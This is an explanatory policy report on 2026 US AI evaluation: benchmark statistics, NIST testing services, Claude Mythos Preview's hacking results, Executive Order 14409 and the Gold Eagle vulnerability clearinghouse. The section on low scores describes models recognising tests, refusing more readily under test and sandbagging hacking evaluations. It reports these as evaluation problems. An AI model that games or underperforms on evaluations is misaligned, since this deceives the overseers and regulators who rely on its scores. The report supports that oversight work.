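AI 800-2 tells evaluators to report uncertainty. A companion report from February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), shows how to calculate it. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. The best estimate may be 70% for both, but generalised accuracy is less certain because the questions in the test might happen to be easier than most.

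Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and a model attempts each question five times. On each attempt, it has a 90% chance of solving an easy question and a 50% chance of solving a hard one. Its expected score is 70%.

To find the uncertainty for these 100 questions, a statistician needs only the luck in individual attempts. An attempt with probability p of success has a variance, a measure of spread, of p × (1 − p). This comes to 0.09 for an easy question and 0.25 for a hard one, or 0.17 on average. With 5 × 100 attempts, the margin that covers 95% of likely errors is

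1.96 × √(0.17 / 500) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

For questions of this kind in general, there is a second source of luck, the choice of questions. The model's success rate on each question is 20 points above or below the average, which gives a variance between questions of 0.2² = 0.04. The margin becomes

1.96 × √((0.04 + 0.17 / 5) / 100) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points.

Suppose a rule sets a pass mark of 67%, and a model passes only if its whole 95% range is above the mark. The range is 66.4% to 73.6% for these specific questions and 64.7% to 75.3% for questions of this kind in general. Both ranges start below 67%, so the model fails on either one, even though its score is three points above the mark.

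Further testing would change one of those results. With ten attempts at each question, the range for these questions would start at 67.4%, and the model would pass. But no number of further attempts would be enough for questions of this kind. Even unlimited attempts would leave a margin of 3.9 points, because the tester would still have only 100 questions. The tester would have to write more of them:

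| Questions | Attempts at each | Margin for these questions | Margin for questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 8.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.6 points | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 20 | 1.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 500 | 1 | 3.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 320 | 5 | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |

The second and fourth rows both take 500 attempts, but spreading them over 500 questions gives a smaller margin for questions of this kind. New questions take a lot of work to write, however, especially when each needs a real software flaw and a safe copy of the vulnerable program. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a rule for when to stop repeating questions. Extra attempts add little precision once the average variance of an attempt, divided by the number of attempts, is much smaller than the variance between questions. In the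 example, five attempts give 0.034, compared with a variance between questions of 0.04, so repeating still helps. Twenty attempts give 0.0085, so further repetition would be mostly wasted.

Officials who write a rule about dangerous capability must also decide how to treat uncertain scores. In the example, the burden was on showing that the model was good enough. If 67% were instead the level at which officials started to restrict a model, a cautious official might restrict any model whose range reached 67%. With the same margin of 5.3 points, that would include a model that scored 62%. An official who wanted clear proof of danger would not restrict even the model that scored 70%. Anyone who attaches consequences to a benchmark has to make this choice, including the NSA with its classified one.

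### The statistical model in AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues recommend a technique called a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM. A simple version looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ, where δ ~ N(0, τ²)

The first part is the formula behind CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, rewritten in terms of odds. As before, θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. Here p is the chance that the model solves the question, and log is the natural logarithm. The second part adds the assumption that difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ².

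Statisticians call the model "mixed" because it treats ability as a fixed, unknown number and question difficulties as random draws from a larger population. Treating difficulties as random lets them draw conclusions about questions that weren't on the test. Military testers use the same method. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains how it accounts for day-to-day variation in a weapons trial, so that the results apply beyond the days of testing.

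In the worked example, the model's ability θ is about 1.1, while δ is −1.1 for an easy question and 1.1 for a hard one. With these values, the formula gives the original chances of 90% and 50%. The model would have a 75% chance of answering a question of middling difficulty (δ = 0) correctly, which is higher than its accuracy of 70%. An analyst therefore cannot read generalised accuracy directly from θ and has to average the chance of success over the whole range of difficulties.

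The researchers tried the technique on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks, which cover difficult science questions, reasoning puzzles and general knowledge in many languages. It gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. In the science benchmark, the models found chemistry particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels did little to predict which questions the models would struggle with.

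The greater precision depends on the assumptions being roughly right. In the worked example they are not, because the questions form two separate groups instead of a bell curve. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, acknowledges that a GLMM requires more assumptions than simpler methods, though it also gives analysts some ways to check them. UK AISI has developed a related system called HiBayES for data with several layers, such as repeated attempts at questions within subjects. The institute warns that conventional methods can make models seem more or less capable than they are.

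A larger difficulty for cyber tests is that the results apply only to "questions of this kind". The 41 flaws in ExploitBench all come from one part of one browser, so statistics can extend the result to similar flaws in the same software, but not to hospital networks or power stations. The small number of tasks also makes the results less precise. On a pass-or-fail test with 41 tasks and one attempt at each, a model that solved about half would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. None of the three benchmarks in AI 800-3 concerns hacking, so the report doesn't show how well the method works on small sets of long and expensive tasks.

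### A testing service with secret questions

Better statistics cannot fix a test if the model has already learned the answers. On July 24, 2026, NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched a service to prevent this, called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations supply a private dataset and a task. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data in a closed environment. It treats the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. NIST will publish the results for each model, with margins of error.

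The service is at a very early stage. It opened with three tasks: reading electrical measurements of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking genetic variants, and deciding whether video frames show a public safety event. None of them involves software flaws or attacks on AI systems. In August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one entrant, "Example Model 1". Its average error rate on the genetics task was 56%, slightly worse than guessing, so the entry was probably a demonstration of the scoring system.

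The road map NIST (2026) issued at the launch describes four phases of growth and, eventually, hundreds of tasks. These could include cyber tasks, but the plan doesn't promise any or provide for classified data. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, because AITE has so few of either. In AI 800-3's terms, AITE can measure benchmark accuracy on its own tasks but can't yet support claims about AI ability in general.

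Keeping test questions secret also makes errors in them harder to find. Researchers found the errors in τ-bench only because they could examine its tasks. A neutral host such as NIST reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### A framework for whole systems

A benchmark usually tests a model on its own, but an organisation uses a model as part of a system that includes staff, documents and other software. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 7, 2026) addresses this with a four-stage method for combining several tests into one assessment, much as a decathlon combines ten events. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation starts from its own goals and selects "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which correspond to the qualities it wants to measure.

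A hospital considering an AI assistant for its staff might, for example, include one event in which nurses use it for ordinary work and another in which security staff hide malicious instructions in patient files. The hospital would learn little about either from a benchmark score alone. The framework covers nearly every type of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. It is so general that two organisations can follow it and produce results that nobody can compare. It is a better guide for a customer deciding whether to adopt a product than for a government ranking frontier models by cyber capability. Comments closed on October 6.

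In a separate draft released on November 9, NIST (2026) classifies attacks on AI systems, particularly those on agents, and the known defences against them. The draft gives testers a common vocabulary and is open for comment until December 18.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

The Princeton researchers made the most detailed criticism of AI 800-2. They support its structure but say it focuses on what a model can do and pays too little attention to how reliably the model does it. They tested 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The same agent often succeeded and failed at the same task under identical conditions, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make it fail.

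Two models can each score 70% on 100 tasks but differ in reliability. One might always solve the same 70 tasks and never the other 30, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. Given five attempts at each task, the first model would solve 70 tasks on all five attempts, and the second only about 17. A business would prefer the first model because the business can learn which tasks not to give it. An attacker might well prefer the second, which would solve nearly every task at least once. A model can therefore be too unreliable for office work but still dangerous as a hacking tool.

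The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, while the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want evaluators to report how severe the failures were, since deleting a company's database is much worse than returning an answer in the wrong format. Their case for repetition is strong, particularly for cyber tests, but they describe their findings as preliminary, and the study includes no models released in 2026.

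NIST had published part of an answer in February, before the Princeton comment. The method in AI 800-3 separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which is the difference between the two models above. In one of its examples, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning puzzles. On puzzles about simple tables, they tended to get each question consistently right or consistently wrong. On puzzles about logical fallacies, their answers to the same question varied more. CAISI said in advance that it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2, and it has issued no public response. But the international network's July guide refers readers to the Princeton group's research, alongside NIST's draft.

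### What the civil rights groups wanted added

Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, raised a different objection in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They praised the attempt to make evaluations more rigorous but argued that the draft gives no adequate guidance on testing for discrimination. NFHA had tried out the draft by checking whether language models steered home buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, because a test can follow every later step correctly and still miss the harm that matters most.

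The groups asked NIST to treat discriminatory output as a form of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess wherever civil rights law applies. They also wanted stricter standards for uses such as housing, lending and criminal justice, and monitoring after a system goes into service. NIST has not answered the letter publicly, though it has published a separate report on such monitoring, AI 800-4. NIST seems unlikely to agree to the request on discrimination, because the Trump administration left that subject out of the centre's list of tasks.

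A missing test for discrimination doesn't make a cyber score less accurate, but the problems the alliance ran into can affect any test that is graded automatically, including cyber tests. Its staff found invented answers and faulty prompts only by reading the raw results, after the automatic scoring had missed them. They also worried that a company might withdraw the AI model they used as a judge, which would break the test.

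### Why a low score may be wrong

The margins of error in AI 800-3 account for random variation but not systematic error. Suppose a model could solve 70% of a set of tasks, but a badly designed tool lowers its score to 62%. More attempts and questions would narrow the margin around 62%, making the tester more confident in a score that is eight points too low.

Many ordinary decisions can have this effect. The tester may stop the agent too early, give it an awkward way to enter commands or leave it without a program that any hacker would have. Safeguards may block it from attempting a task. Capability elicitation, which means finding the conditions under which a model performs at its best, takes time and skill. An attacker with months to spare may do it better than an evaluator with a week. AI 800-2 addresses this problem directly with its aim of getting the best from each model, and the guide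 from NAAIMES adds advice on elicitation. However, the guide does not cover tests of safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for the particular problems of testing agents, which are central to cyber evaluations.

A model can also distort the result by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Leading models sometimes do recognise tests, perhaps because the company in the scenario has an implausible name or the files look artificial, and some mention this in their written reasoning. In a test of its safeguards, such a model may refuse a harmful request that it would accept from a real customer, which makes it look safer to release than it is. In a test of hacking skill, it might look less capable than it is by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

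Hidden questions, like those in AITE, offer little protection against a model recognising that it is being tested, because it can do so without having seen the questions before. More realistic settings help, as does comparing versions of a test with and without the details that make it look like one. Transcripts may show that a model identified the situation as a possible test, but a model can do this without writing it down.

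These problems make a low score weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability. A model that builds a working exploit without cheating can do so under those conditions, but a failure may result from the model's lack of ability, the tools, the time limit or the model's reaction to being tested. A developer who hopes to stay below a government threshold has little incentive to find the cause of a failure.

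## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos and the shelved draft order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. The Trump administration had scrapped Biden's reporting rules on its first day, but within a month of Anthropic's announcement it was considering whether to examine new models before their release. By May 21 it had an executive order ready to sign, but Trump called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin.

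### What Anthropic disclosed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model on real software. Anthropic placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely each was to contain one. Separate copies then worked on different files, reading the code, running the program to test their guesses, and writing up what they found. The model had already come close to the top score on most of Anthropic's benchmarks. Real software was also a better test because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has found.

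The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was in how it tracked which data had reached the receiver. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, it numbers the data, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range made sense, but not the start. It also compared positions by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which gives wrong answers when they are more than about two billion apart. An attacker could therefore report a range whose start appeared to be both before the gap and after all the data already acknowledged. OpenBSD would delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash the machine.

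Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in its ability to exploit flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web programs, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash at level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully updated programs.

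Anthropic's model gained this ability through general improvements in coding and reasoning, not specific training, so other developers could expect their models to gain it too. Users also needed little skill. Engineers with no security training asked for an attack overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. For some of these, it published cryptographic hashes, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later that it had already found them. The claim of thousands of serious flaws also depended largely on the model's own severity ratings. Paid experts reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them, but Anthropic sends its experts the flaws that look most severe, so the rate may not hold for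 the others. The exploit counts are stronger evidence, since a tester can check an exploit by running it.

### Why Anthropic restricted access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company shared the model with selected organisations instead of releasing it publicly. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received it for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It wanted these organisations to repair their software before models of similar ability became widely available.

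Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes, which people once feared would help attackers but which are now a standard defensive tool. They thought attackers might gain more in the short term if developers released the models carelessly. Anthropic planned to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs and to try them first on a less capable model.

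Despite the restriction, members of a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The head start was short, because by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and UK AISI that Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

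### The White House changes course

The government was in a dispute with Anthropic when the news came. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk", which barred it from Pentagon contracts. Even so, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, quickly called in the heads of the big banks to warn them about Mythos, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

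Civilian agencies soon wanted the model, partly to look for weak points in the electric grid and the financial system. Some officials remained suspicious, and one told Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" to win friends in government (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). But by the end of April the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the Pentagon's label.

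Mythos sped up work that had already begun. Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026) reported that ONCD was drafting an AI security framework in February. In the last week of April, the office held two meetings on the new models, one with technology and security companies and the other with trade groups. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), it was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. Of the reported proposals, this plan came closest to a common technical standard, because the Pentagon would have led the tests for every supplier. But the reports mentioned no specific tests or pass mark, and the plan did not cover models sold only to the public.

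Within days, the White House was weighing a broader idea, an order that would set up a group of officials and technology executives to design oversight of all new models, with formal government review as one option. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, went further and suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

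Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep its leading role, while the intelligence agencies wanted a larger role. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described the dispute as a sharp split in the administration.

### CAISI's agreements of May 5

During this argument, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover joint research and tests before and after release, often on versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities.

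The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because, as Kahn pointed out, CAISI's own experts don't necessarily have the secret information or advanced hacking expertise of the national security agencies. CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by then, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations concerned hacking or what they had found.

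NIST described any product improvements resulting from the tests as voluntary. Its announcement mentions no requirement to submit every model, wait for the results before a release, or fix what the testers find.

By May 11 the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that neither Commerce nor the White House had responded to a request for comment. The removal came during the dispute over who should lead the testing, but no public evidence links the two or shows that the agreements had ended.

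### What the draft order contained

On May 19, ONCD briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the developer Reflection AI and companies from several other industries on a planned executive order, The Information reported. Politico later published the seven-page draft, which PPC Land (2026) quotes at length. The draft already called for the classified benchmark and gave the NSA director a role in choosing covered frontier models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA would have had 60 days to develop the benchmark.

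Under the draft, a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose trusted partners who would receive it next. The government could have access for up to 90 days before the trusted partners did, although most news reports described the period as up to 90 days before the public release. A developer that gave the government 90 days and its partners another 30 would therefore have released the model to the public 120 days after the government first received it.

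All of this was voluntary, and the draft already had the signed order's clause on preclearance. But according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, the draft did not settle what the government should do if its tests showed that a model was dangerous.

### How the signing fell through

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, did the most to stop the order. Officials had briefed him on it that week, and he had told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter period of government access. On the morning of the ceremony, he called Trump and argued against it.

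*Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report, gives the fullest account of his objections. He feared that developers would in practice need government approval to release a model, that reviews would delay minor updates, and that the delays would help China. He also warned that a future administration could abuse the system. The drafters answered that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind a future president.

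The drafters' last point is true but incomplete, since a later administration could impose compulsory tests more easily if the agencies already had a benchmark and experienced staff. Sacks's worry about delay also had some basis. If American models led by eight months, as CAISI estimated, a developer that held back a finished model for 90 days would lose more than a third of that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the developer could do its own final tests and repairs in that time.

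The role of other executives is disputed. The Post reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump. Musk replied that he spoke to the president only after the decision and didn't know what was in the order, and Meta said Zuckerberg's call also came afterwards, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, according to some people, several chief executives couldn't attend the signing. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

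### Fourteen days, ninety days or a compulsory review

OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the voluntary system, while other companies, which the press reports do not name, asked the White House to cut the government's access from 90 days to 14. A shorter period would also have reduced the agencies' workload. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If all six had qualified and their developers had allowed the full access period, the government would have been testing about six models at a time under a 90-day limit, but only about one under a 14-day limit. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to test so many.

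*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports two narrower concerns from a technology industry source: the Treasury had no obvious expertise in software flaws, and a company that shared a model with the US government might be unable to share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

Some of Trump's supporters thought the draft too weak. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 others signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Mitchell reported that some administration officials had wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. That would have put pressure on developers, although those not seeking federal contracts could still have refused. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that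 threaten national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, but a separate YouGov poll found similarly strong support for giving officials early access to models.

Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order within days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. On June 2, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. Sacks accepted it, saying in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* that developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

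### Informal limits on Mythos and GPT-5.6

Even without an order, the government was already influencing who could use advanced models. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to around 120. Besides security, officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. Kahn called the intervention "a kind of ad hoc licensing" and noted that OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 did not receive the same scrutiny. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to another 150 organisations.

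Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without the draft order, officials would still intervene, but privately and on terms they set case by case. Events in June partly supported this argument, but also showed that the practice continued after an order was signed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. With Mythos, Anthropic had restricted the model on its own initiative, and the White House had objected to a wider release.

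A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI complied, and Fortune (2026) reported that customers would need government clearance before getting the new model. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The request was informal, but OpenAI had good reason not to refuse, because less than two weeks earlier Anthropic had shut off its two most advanced models to comply with a Commerce Department order.

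## June 2026: how Executive Order 14409 works

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary procedure for developers to show the government their most capable models early. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is three pages long and leaves most of the detail to the agencies.

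### One model's path through section 3

Section 3 contains the procedure for AI models. Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron, which it plans to give to some banks and security companies on March 1 and to the public on April 1.

The developer can first ask the government, while Heron is still in training, whether it is a covered frontier model. Asking this early helps the developer plan the release. It can also choose not to ask, because the order doesn't require developers to take part or penalize them if they don't. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system could have gaps if major developers declined.

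Officials then run the classified benchmark on Heron. They need access to the model to do this, but the order's access period applies only to models that already count as covered. It is unclear how long the benchmark may take, or whether that time counts towards the 30 days that follow. Officials share their assessment "as appropriate", so the developer might receive detailed results or little more than a yes or no.

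The benchmark measures only cyber capability, which is one of the two kinds of vulnerability risk. Two models that were equally good at hacking would get the same designation, even if one resisted jailbreaks and anyone could jailbreak the other. Yet reported jailbreaks apparently prompted the June directive to Anthropic.

Next, the NSA director decides whether Heron is covered. Just after mentioning the threshold, the order assigns the director "such a determination", a phrase that could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. Since nobody else has the job of judging individual models, the director probably does both.

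If Heron is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. That access could start on January 30, 61 days before the public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before the public release. On that reading, the government would first see Heron on March 2, a day after the banks. The order sets no length for the partners' early access and doesn't specify when the government's access should begin if a developer skips partners.

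The order also leaves open what "access" means. It could mean an ordinary account, a version without safeguards or a copy of the model's weights. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against theft or leaks by insiders. Developers have reason to want these protections because, as the Congressional Research Service noted, participants might face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results, and a government store of such details could attract attackers.

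The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Their choice matters commercially, because a bank with early access can start finding and fixing its own flaws before its rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* pointed out that the government gains a say in which firms go first. The order contains no selection criteria and no way to settle a disagreement. Section 2 does direct CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, whereas Anthropic's named partners for Mythos Preview had been mostly large companies.

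### Who leads and who advises

The order divides the work like this:

| Body | Designing the benchmark and procedure | Deciding what is covered | Forming the clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads jointly | No stated role | Leads |
| NSA | Leads jointly | Decides | Advises |
| CISA | Leads jointly | Advises | Advises |
| ONCD | Advises | Advises | Advises |
| President's science adviser | Advises | Advises | No stated role |
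| Commerce, through NIST | Advises | No stated role | No stated role |

Outside summaries differ on who is in charge of the benchmark. IAPS, an AI policy institute, lists the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, as the order itself does. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a group of agencies led by the NSA. That description is probably closer to how the system works, because the NSA's director makes the final decision.

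Commerce came out of the spring's dispute over testing with a limited role. NIST advises on the design but has no stated part in deciding which models are covered. The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it doesn't cancel CAISI's agreements with developers. Two sets of government testers could therefore examine the same model, and the order doesn't set out how they should share the work.

The NSA is a good choice to be in charge of the test because its staff know how foreign governments break into networks and can use secret information about real attacks to write realistic tasks. Publishing those tasks would let developers train on them and could show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about most. CISA knows the power, water and other systems that an attack might hit, and the Treasury works closely with the banks.

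But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't check the tasks for errors the way they did with τ-bench. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model may not learn why, and the order provides no way to appeal.

The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so a model that is very good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during early access, but it doesn't specify whether the NSA could use one in its own operations.

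The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects to state-run review more generally. It warns of groupthink among security officials, of companies gaining influence over their reviewers, and of the state seeing more of developers' private algorithms and weights. It supports the existing system, in which researchers report flaws directly to the people who can fix them, and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a success. The argument is reasonable for finding flaws but less convincing for measuring models, since Glasswing depended on a developer that chose to hold its model back.

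Leaving NIST out of the final decision is harder to defend than including the NSA. NIST had published methods for calculating the uncertainty in a score only four months earlier, and its staff could have audited the NSA's method under the same secrecy rules.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order's other main creation is a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software. On July 14, twelve days after the deadline, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was running under the name Gold Eagle.

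Suppose twenty companies use the same AI model to search a popular open-source program, and all find the same flaw. The program's maintainer, perhaps a volunteer, receives twenty reports of it, along with others about flaws that don't exist. A clearinghouse could combine the duplicates, throw out the false reports and tell the maintainer what to fix first. It could then tell hospitals and power companies which patches to install first. Better still, it could arrange for some of the twenty companies to search other programs.

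Gold Eagle first sorts the vulnerability reports. Those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in an older system called VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Coordinated disclosure means telling a program's developer about a flaw privately, so that a fix can be ready before the flaw becomes public. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and analysts at its CERT Coordination Center handle the cases.

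The clearinghouse can't order a company to repair anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted. CISA has more power over civilian federal agencies. After Trump signed the order, CISA issued a directive encouraging these agencies to prioritize flaws by the risk they pose and how easily an attacker could exploit them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, suggests that private companies could use the directive as a model.

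It has been less clear who runs Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. SC Media reported that the administration hadn't named the agency responsible for daily operations. By September, Wiley Rein said the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon managed it.

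The Treasury's leading role has drawn the most criticism. It was given the lead partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told the site that researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and had working relationships with CISA, but had none with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, argued that Congress had given this job to CISA and that the administration should rebuild that agency, which it had cut heavily.

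### Is Gold Eagle working?

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive still found it unclear how much value the programme would create, and Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether the programme had helped.

Experts disagreed about which of its jobs were worth doing. Moussouris thought that checking reports and removing duplicates would be valuable if the government did it well. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thought checking was already a bit outdated, because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from ones an AI model had invented. He saw more use in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Speed matters here, since patches came an average of seven days after exploits,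 according to a March report by the security company Mandiant.

Stamos saw no need for the government to step in, since private companies were doing the work well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have started their own coordination projects. Chainguard's project gives Lorenc a stake in the question, but he said he hoped to work with the government's clearinghouse.

Money and staff are a more immediate problem. The order relies on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months. Reports that Gold Eagle sorts quickly might then pile up in VINCE.

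Companies also have legal reasons to hold back. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some of this liability. But Wiley Rein cautioned that the act might not cover everything companies do through Gold Eagle, and that it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said that getting industry to participate could be one of the biggest challenges.

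A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for foreign spies and criminals, and the agencies' own security is somewhat concerning. Luta Security noted that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud account had been in a public code repository for six months. In November, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported a cyber incident at the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime. Neither case shows that anyone has broken into Gold Eagle or VINCE, but companies will probably consider both before sharing their secrets.

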